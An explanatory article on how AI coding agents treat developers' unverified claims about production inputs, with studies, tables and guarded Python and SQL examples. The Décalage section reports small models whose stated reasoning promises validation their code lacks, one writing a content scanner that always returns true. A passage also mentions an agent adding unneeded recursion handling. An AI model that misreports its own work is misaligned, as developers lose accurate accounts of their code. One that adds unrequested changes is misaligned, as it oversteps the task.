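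Checking the notes in a separate step, then showing the reviewer which ones the code contradicted, was more reliable. In a test on new functions, with the method fixed in advance, this raised detection from 54% to 66% for deepseek-chat. The rise for qwen-plus, from 78% to 84%, wasn't significant.

A production claim is harder to check than these notes because the function's own code usually can't confirm or refute it. A careful checker who saw only the discount function could at most report that the claim is unconfirmed. That report would still be useful, because a reviewer should notice when an unguarded function depends on an unconfirmed precondition. None of these experiments measured how often reviewers overlook a missing guard because they read a false production claim.

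### How a claim outlives the conversation

A model that relies on a claim may also write the claim into the program:

```python
def discounted_total(total, percent):
    # The website validates percent, so it is always 0 to 100.
    return total * (1 - percent / 100)
```

Months later, another developer or agent opens this file. The comment looks like documentation, and the tests beside it, which use discounts of 0, 25 and 100%, all pass. The comment, the tests and the original author's decision not to add a check all go back to one sentence in a chat, but they seem like three separate pieces of evidence that the function is safe to a reader who can't see that chat.

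If the model leaves out the comment, the reader isn't misled by a false statement but also has no sign that the function depends on anything.

Cuadron and Gupta measured what happens when agents build on unverified code, although the errors came from the agents themselves, not from false user claims. They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. An agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code left after the previous one. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but nobody told the agent the results.

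On average, the agents completed 95% of individual requests, but finished only 51% of the chains with code that passed every test. Much of this gap would appear even if the requests in a chain were independent, because 20 requests that each have a 95% chance of success would all succeed only 36% of the time. The agents completed 39% of the chains without failing a request or breaking an earlier test, which is close to 36%.

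The code underneath each request gives better evidence that errors spread. Averaged over the ten agents, a request failed 6.5% of the time if no earlier request in the chain was still failing, 11.7% if one was, 17.6% if two were, and 26.4% if three or more were. Some of this increase reflects harder projects, so the researchers took requests that came straight after an unnoticed failure and also ran them on the original developers' code. The same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on the agents' faulty code. When an agent's earlier work had passed its tests, failure rates on its code and the developers' code differed by less than four points.

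In another run, when an agent's code failed a request's hidden tests, the agent got one chance to repair it in a new conversation, with the original request and a very short notice that verification had failed. This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points for individual agents. But the repairs sometimes damaged other parts of the program, and the share of chains in which an agent broke a previously passing test rose by 3 to 9 points.

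In a version where the agent continued the same conversation, GPT-5.6 repaired 30% of its failures after one bare notice and 46% when the notice named the failing tests. Repeating the bare notice for up to eight rounds raised the repair rate to 54%, which left almost half of the failures in place.

These repairs began when a hidden test failed. The developers of the 140 projects had written those tests for behaviour they already knew they wanted. If all the web shop's developers believed that discounts never exceed 100%, the project might have no test with a 150% discount, and the agent would never receive the notice.

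## Ways to reduce the risk and their limits

Developers who make false claims usually believe them, so the most dependable remedies work even if no one notices the mistake. One is a guard, which tests the condition on every call. Other remedies involve checking whether the claim is true or making models more careful, but the evidence for those is weaker.

### Guarded specialisation

For the discount function, the remedy is the range check shown earlier, which raises an error if `not 0 <= percent <= 100`. This check also rejects Python's special "not a number" value, which a visitor can produce by sending "nan" if the server uses `float` to turn the text of a request into a number. Many programmers would write the condition as `percent < 0 or percent > 100`, which looks equivalent but lets that value through, because it is neither less than 0 nor greater than 100. The function then returns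 a total that isn't a number either.

A 150% discount has no sensible result, so rejecting it is enough. An unsorted list often does have a right answer, and code can then use the developer's claim for speed and still cope if it is false. This is *guarded specialisation*: a fast path that relies on a claim, preceded by a check and backed by a general path for cases where the claim fails. Here it is for the function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold:

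```python
def has_close_pair(numbers, threshold):
    in_order = all(a <= b for a, b in zip(numbers, numbers[1:]))
    if not in_order:
        numbers = sorted(numbers)      # general path
    return any(b - a < threshold for a, b in zip(numbers, numbers[1:]))
```

Given 1.0, 5.0, 1.1 and a threshold of 0.5, the function notices that 5.0 comes before 1.1, sorts the list and finds the close pair. For a million numbers already in order, the check and the search take at most about two million comparisons, while sorting a shuffled list of that length takes roughly 20 million. (Python's own sort first looks for stretches that are already in order, so it handles a sorted list in one pass. Always sorting would be simpler here and about as fast, because Python's developers have already built the guarded specialisation into the sort.)

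The check has to test the property that the fast path relies on. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel checked the dimensions of the data but relied on the signs of the numbers. An attacker can also exploit the slower general path by sending many unsorted lists, so a public service may need to limit their length. Because the general path rarely runs, bugs in it can go unnoticed unless the tests include inputs that violate the claim.

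Claims about traffic don't fit this pattern well. If code checks that no other order is in progress, another may arrive before the next line runs. The single database update shown earlier for the mug stock is safer because it needs no such check.

### When the check costs more than the work

A program that checked a million-item list before every binary search would lose the benefit of the search. It can instead put the list in order once, when it stores the data, and keep it that way:

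```python
from bisect import bisect_left

class BlockedAccounts:
    def __init__(self, numbers):
        self._numbers = tuple(sorted(numbers))

    def __contains__(self, number):
        i = bisect_left(self._numbers, number)
        return i < len(self._numbers) and self._numbers[i] == number
```

The class sorts its input and stores the result in a tuple, which other code can't reorder in place. Each search then relies on the program's own sorting, so the developer no longer has to claim anything about the order. To block another account, the program builds a new object. If that happens many times a second, the repeated sorting takes too much time, and a Python set would be a better choice because it needs no order.

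A database can enforce a condition in a similar way:

```sql
ALTER TABLE coupons
  ADD CHECK (percent IS NOT NULL AND percent BETWEEN 0 AND 100);
```

The database now rejects a 150% coupon from any program, but the constraint checks only stored values. A program can still add two valid coupons and get a discount above 100%, so the discount function needs its own check.

Sometimes it is easier to check the result than the input. If a binary search returns an account's position, one comparison confirms the match. Confirming that an account is absent takes more work, and if the list holds blocked accounts, a wrong "absent" result could let one through.

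Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write specialised SAT solvers for 189 families of formulas, each family sharing an origin, at an average cost of $37 per solver. A SAT solver decides whether any choice of true and false for a logical formula's variables makes the whole formula true. Software can check either answer. If the answer is yes, the solver supplies such a choice, which a checker can test by substituting it into the formula. If the answer is no, the solver supplies a proof for a separate program to verify.

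The best specialised solvers scored 12 times better on average than strong general ones, on a measure that combines running time with a penalty for unsolved formulas. The advantage fell to 5 times when the researchers included the time needed to check the answers. On one family of formulas, the specialised solver went from 917 times better to almost four times worse, because it wrote proofs quickly but they took very long to verify.

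### Fast paths written by models

Green and colleagues told the agent to return "UNKNOWN" for any formula without the expected structure, and to "never stretch an unsound fast path". It mostly complied. A second model classified the 567 selected solvers and found that 97.2% had a check to exclude unsuitable formulas, but only 34.2% had a general method to fall back on.

The missing fallbacks mattered when the researchers ran a specialised solver on new circuits for OpenTitan, an open-source hardware security project. It handled 8 of 16 comparisons, about 3.5 times as fast as the existing tool, or 2.2 times as fast with answer checking. It returned "unsupported" for the other eight, while the existing tool finished all 16. Returning "unsupported" is safe, but somebody still has to supply a general method for those cases.

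The researchers also ran each family's best solver on all the other families. The answer checker rejected results in seven combinations, six of them because of a bug in the checking software. The seventh was a real error by a solver that read long lines in pieces and lost a minus sign that fell exactly where one piece ended. A check on the formula's structure wouldn't have caught this, because the structure was fine.

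SeGaBench, the benchmark in *Can Large Language Models Recover Semantic Optimization Opportunities That Compilers Miss?*, tests whether models can find such fast paths in 120 C and C++ cases. Each fast path depends on a property the compiler can't establish, and the evidence for it may be in the function's callers, tests, documentation or performance measurements. The new program must produce the same output as the old one for every valid input.

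The researchers say that code may assume a property if the program's contract guarantees it, but needs a guard, a fast path and a correct fallback if the property depends on run-time data. For example, a C function may run faster if two regions of memory don't overlap. The programmer can promise this to the compiler with the keyword `restrict`, but a false promise can produce wrong results. Alternatively, the function can test for overlap and choose between a fast and a general version.

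Five models answered each case five times:

| Model | Found the property | Also wrote correct code | Also at least 5% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0% | 94.8% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0% | 81.3% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 86.0% | 54.8% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.0% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| Ternary Bonsai 27B | 14.8% | 7.7% | 5.0% |

GPT-5.4 mini found the property slightly more often than DeepSeek did, but wrote correct code much less often. So a model can identify why a shortcut should work and still implement it incorrectly.

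The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is good evidence that a strong model can use a true property without breaking the program, but it doesn't show how models handle false claims, because the hidden properties in SeGaBench were valid or came with a guard. The speedups were also smaller on the 20 cases taken from real scientific software. The median for correct programs was between 1.04 and 1.29 times, depending on the model, compared with 1.95 to 7.29 on the artificial cases. At the low end, the gain is too small to be a good reason to rely on an unchecked claim.

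### Checking the claim

An agent with access to the project can look for what would make the claim true. For the discount function, it would find every caller, work out what values each can pass, and look for a database constraint. Tests are weaker evidence because they cover only the cases somebody thought to try.

If the agent finds a check, it has to read the code closely. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, describe a bug in an Android audio driver. The driver rejected any count above 16 before using the count to fill a 16-item array. It checked the count as a 64-bit number but then stored it in 32 bits. The value −4,294,967,279 passed the check because it isn't above 16, but it became 17 when stored in 32 bits, and the driver wrote past the end of the array. An earlier filter based on a language model and a manual review had both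 missed the bug.

Reading code can also make it seem more dangerous than it is. In another driver, the suspicious code could never run because a build setting, stored separately from the code, had switched it off.

Production logs can show that a claim is false, but they can't prove that it will hold in the future, because a new caller or an attacker can change the inputs later. A log may also omit the relevant cases. For example, a table of completed orders has no row for a request that crashed the server.

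One of the SAT solvers by Green and colleagues failed on a formula unlike those the agent had learned from. Its family had ten ordinary formulas and one with renamed variables and reordered parts. The researchers gave the agent a random selection to learn from and held back the rest, which happened to include the reordered formula. On the held-back formulas, the resulting solver scored about 10,000 times worse than the general solver, but without the reordered one it would have scored 14 times better. The agent could have tested its assumptions on every formula it had and still missed the exception.

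An agent can also ask the developer what should happen if a request contains a percentage of 150. The answer is a requirement, which the developer has the authority to decide, rather than a claim of fact. Asking what stops such a request from reaching the server gives the developer a reason to check. The agent would learn less by asking whether the percentage is really always 0 to 100, because the developer would probably repeat the earlier answer.

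An agent that works overnight may have nobody to answer its questions, and a developer who gets ten such questions a day will stop reading them. Questions make most sense when a guard would take a lot of time to write or run, or when it isn't obvious how to handle a violation. Writing a two-line range check is quicker than asking whether it's needed.

### Bounds that a model invents

Models can also introduce false assumptions of their own. Li, Zhou and colleagues studied this in Evident, a system that separates real bugs from false alarms in bug-finding tools' warnings. For each warning, a language model writes a *harness*, a small program that sets up the inputs and calls the suspicious code. A conventional program analyser then checks whether the error could occur for any of those inputs.

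In the audio driver, a model might reasonably write into the harness that the count is between 0 and 16. The analyser would then correctly find no error in that range and dismiss a real bug. This is the same mistake as relying on a developer's false claim, except that the model made the claim itself.

Evident therefore requires each numeric input to start with the full range its type allows. It compares that range with the range just before the driver's own code begins, and rejects the harness if any values have disappeared. This comparison detects the sort of narrowing that occurred when one model gave an index its full range but then added a line that stopped the program if the index was too large. Two further checks confirm that the analysis reaches the suspicious operation and doesn't skip steps on the way.

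The researchers tested several arrangements on 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were real bugs and 160 were false alarms. These are the results with GPT-5.5:

| Arrangement | False alarms removed | Real bugs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent decides | 124 | 18 |
| Coding agent decides, told to avoid losing bugs | 123 | 11 |
| Model chooses the input values, analyser decides | 116 | 9 |
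| Full input ranges, analyser decides | 99 | 1 |
| Full input ranges and harness checks, analyser decides | 102 | 0 |

The third arrangement lost nine bugs, eight of them because the model made an input range too narrow. The complete system lost no bugs with any of the four models tested. Telling the coding agent to be cautious helped, but the agent still lost more than a quarter of the real bugs.

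Li, Zhou and colleagues didn't test bounds that a user had asserted, but the same approach should in principle work for those too. It would mean analysing the function with every value its type allows, instead of only the claimed range, to see what goes wrong. For the unguarded discount function, this would immediately reveal negative totals.

Ignoring constraints that are real can also cause false alarms. Evident left 58 of the 160 false alarms in place, including nine in which the harness had skipped a caller that would have rejected the bad input. Evident's range check covers single numbers but not relationships between them, such as a start date that always comes before an end date. The check also isn't designed for a model that tries to get around it.

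### Security training and security prompts

Training could make a model consider attacks even if the request gives it no reason to. *SecPI* describes one way to do this. The researchers selected 1,327 ordinary programming tasks in which a careless solution could have a security weakness. They instructed a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, to list the likely weaknesses in each task and prevent them in its solution. They then trained other models to produce the same reasoning and code without the instruction. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the whole process cost less than $100.

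On CWEval, a benchmark that tests programs for both correctness and security, this raised QwQ-32B's share of correct and secure programs from 48.2% to 62.2%. On BaxBench, which requires a model to write a whole server application, the share rose only from 18.4% to 22.0%, leaving nearly four in five attempts broken or insecure.

The researchers compared their models with PurpCode, which Liu, Diwan and colleagues had published in July 2025. PurpCode's training used reinforcement learning on 78,000 samples and also aimed to make the model resist harmful requests. According to *SecPI*, 30.9% of PurpCode's programs on CWEval were both correct and secure, and 64.1% of its correct programs were secure. PurpCode started from a model that hadn't learned to reason at length, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the training method.

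The prompts in these tests gave both models a task, sometimes with a request for secure code, but no false claims about production conditions. It is therefore unknown whether the models would keep their trained habits if a user wrote, for example, "the names were cleaned upstream".

An experiment in *SecPI* gives some reason for doubt. A model trained on DeepSeek R1's answers did much worse when the researchers had told DeepSeek exactly which weaknesses each task could have than when DeepSeek had to identify them itself. The researchers attribute this to DeepSeek taking the list as given and skipping the analysis. A model could treat a developer's reassurance in the same way, though the experiment didn't test that.

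Adding a security instruction to the prompt is easier than training, but it can make ordinary code worse. On LiveCodeBench, such instructions lowered the share of correct programs by 4.1 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and 6.2 for o3. Training can also lower scores, which changed by between −6.8 and +2 points for the models in *SecPI*.

A security prompt can also change what a model writes about its code more than it changes the code. *Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) on 166 sections from public requirements documents. One prompt asked for C++ code, and the other asked for secure, defensive code with input validation. The models had to explain their reasoning in short steps before writing each function.

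With the security prompt, the share of reasoning steps about matters such as validation and threats rose from 7.1% to 18.1%, and the share of functions with a recognisable check rose from 23% to 39%. But the researchers' search found no check in half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned one. One model explained how it would parse a web page and scan it for harmful content, then wrote a function that always returned "true".

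The extra caution wasn't clearly aimed at the requirements that needed it. Security reasoning rose by 9.8 points on security-related requirements and by 11.2 points on the others. The steps also mentioned specific parts of the code less often.

Mahmud and colleagues identified checks by searching for certain patterns, such as a size comparison, so they may have missed some checks and counted irrelevant ones. Larger models may also carry out their plans more reliably. Still, a developer who reads "I will validate the percentage" should look for the code that does it.

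### Why a rule to distrust users fails

A company could tell its coding agents to ignore everything developers say about production. That would prevent some failures, but true claims are common and useful. No study has measured how many claims about production are false. If 50 in 1,000 were, the rule would discard 950 true claims to block 50 false ones. Some of the checks that agents added as a result would also do damage, as when Claude rewrote Vendetect to handle deep recursion that never occurred. Others would make a binary search too slow to be worth using.

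Removing only the false claims would be better, but a filter can't do this from the request alone, because a true claim and a false one can have identical wording. It could still catch claims that conflict with general knowledge, such as a statement that nobody can get around a web form. It could also flag claims about data from outside the program, which would show the developer where a guard is most likely to matter, but not which of those claims are false.

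A narrower rule avoids most of these problems. Under it, the model keeps quick checks wherever data crosses a trust boundary, whatever the developer says, and freely uses the developer's claims to choose a faster method when the code can fall back on a general one.

### What a developer can do now

The web shop's developer can put the claim, the check and a warning in the function that first reads the percentage from a request:

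```python
import logging

def read_percent(text):
    """Read a discount percentage from a customer's request.

    Reported by the web team, March 2026: the form sends 0 to 100.
    Requests can bypass the form, so keep the check below.
    """
    percent = float(text)
    if not 0 <= percent <= 100:
        logging.warning("Discount outside 0-100: %s", percent)
        raise ValueError("percent must be between 0 and 100")
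    return percent
```

The note records who made the claim and when, so a later reader can ask whether it is still true. It also distinguishes what the form does from what the server can receive. A comment that said only "percent is always 0 to 100" could lead the next programmer or agent to delete the check. Tests with 150, −10 and "nan" make that harder, because they fail if someone removes the check. Claims in an agent's standing notes also need a date.

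The check belongs at the trust boundary, which here is the point where the server reads the request. Functions that receive the value later can rely on that check as long as nothing changes the value in between. If the shop lets customers combine coupons, for example, the program has to check the sum again. A function with several callers should keep its own check, because someone may add a caller that skips `read_percent`.

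The warning lets the developer count violations. A sudden rise could come from a website bug, a new partner's software or an attack. A count of zero doesn't justify removing the check, for the same reason that a clean log can't prove the claim.

Monitoring also helps with conditions that take too long to check every time. A program that searches a million-item list thousands of times a second could check once a minute that the list is sorted, which takes about a millisecond at a nanosecond per comparison. If the list became unsorted, the program might give wrong answers for up to a minute before the check caught it, which may be tolerable for product listings but not for blocked accounts.

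To check a claim about traffic, the developer can set an alert well above the stated level. The alert should track how many requests overlap as well as the daily total. If it tracked only the daily total, a shop with 100 orders a day would get no warning when all of them arrived in the minute after a sale began.
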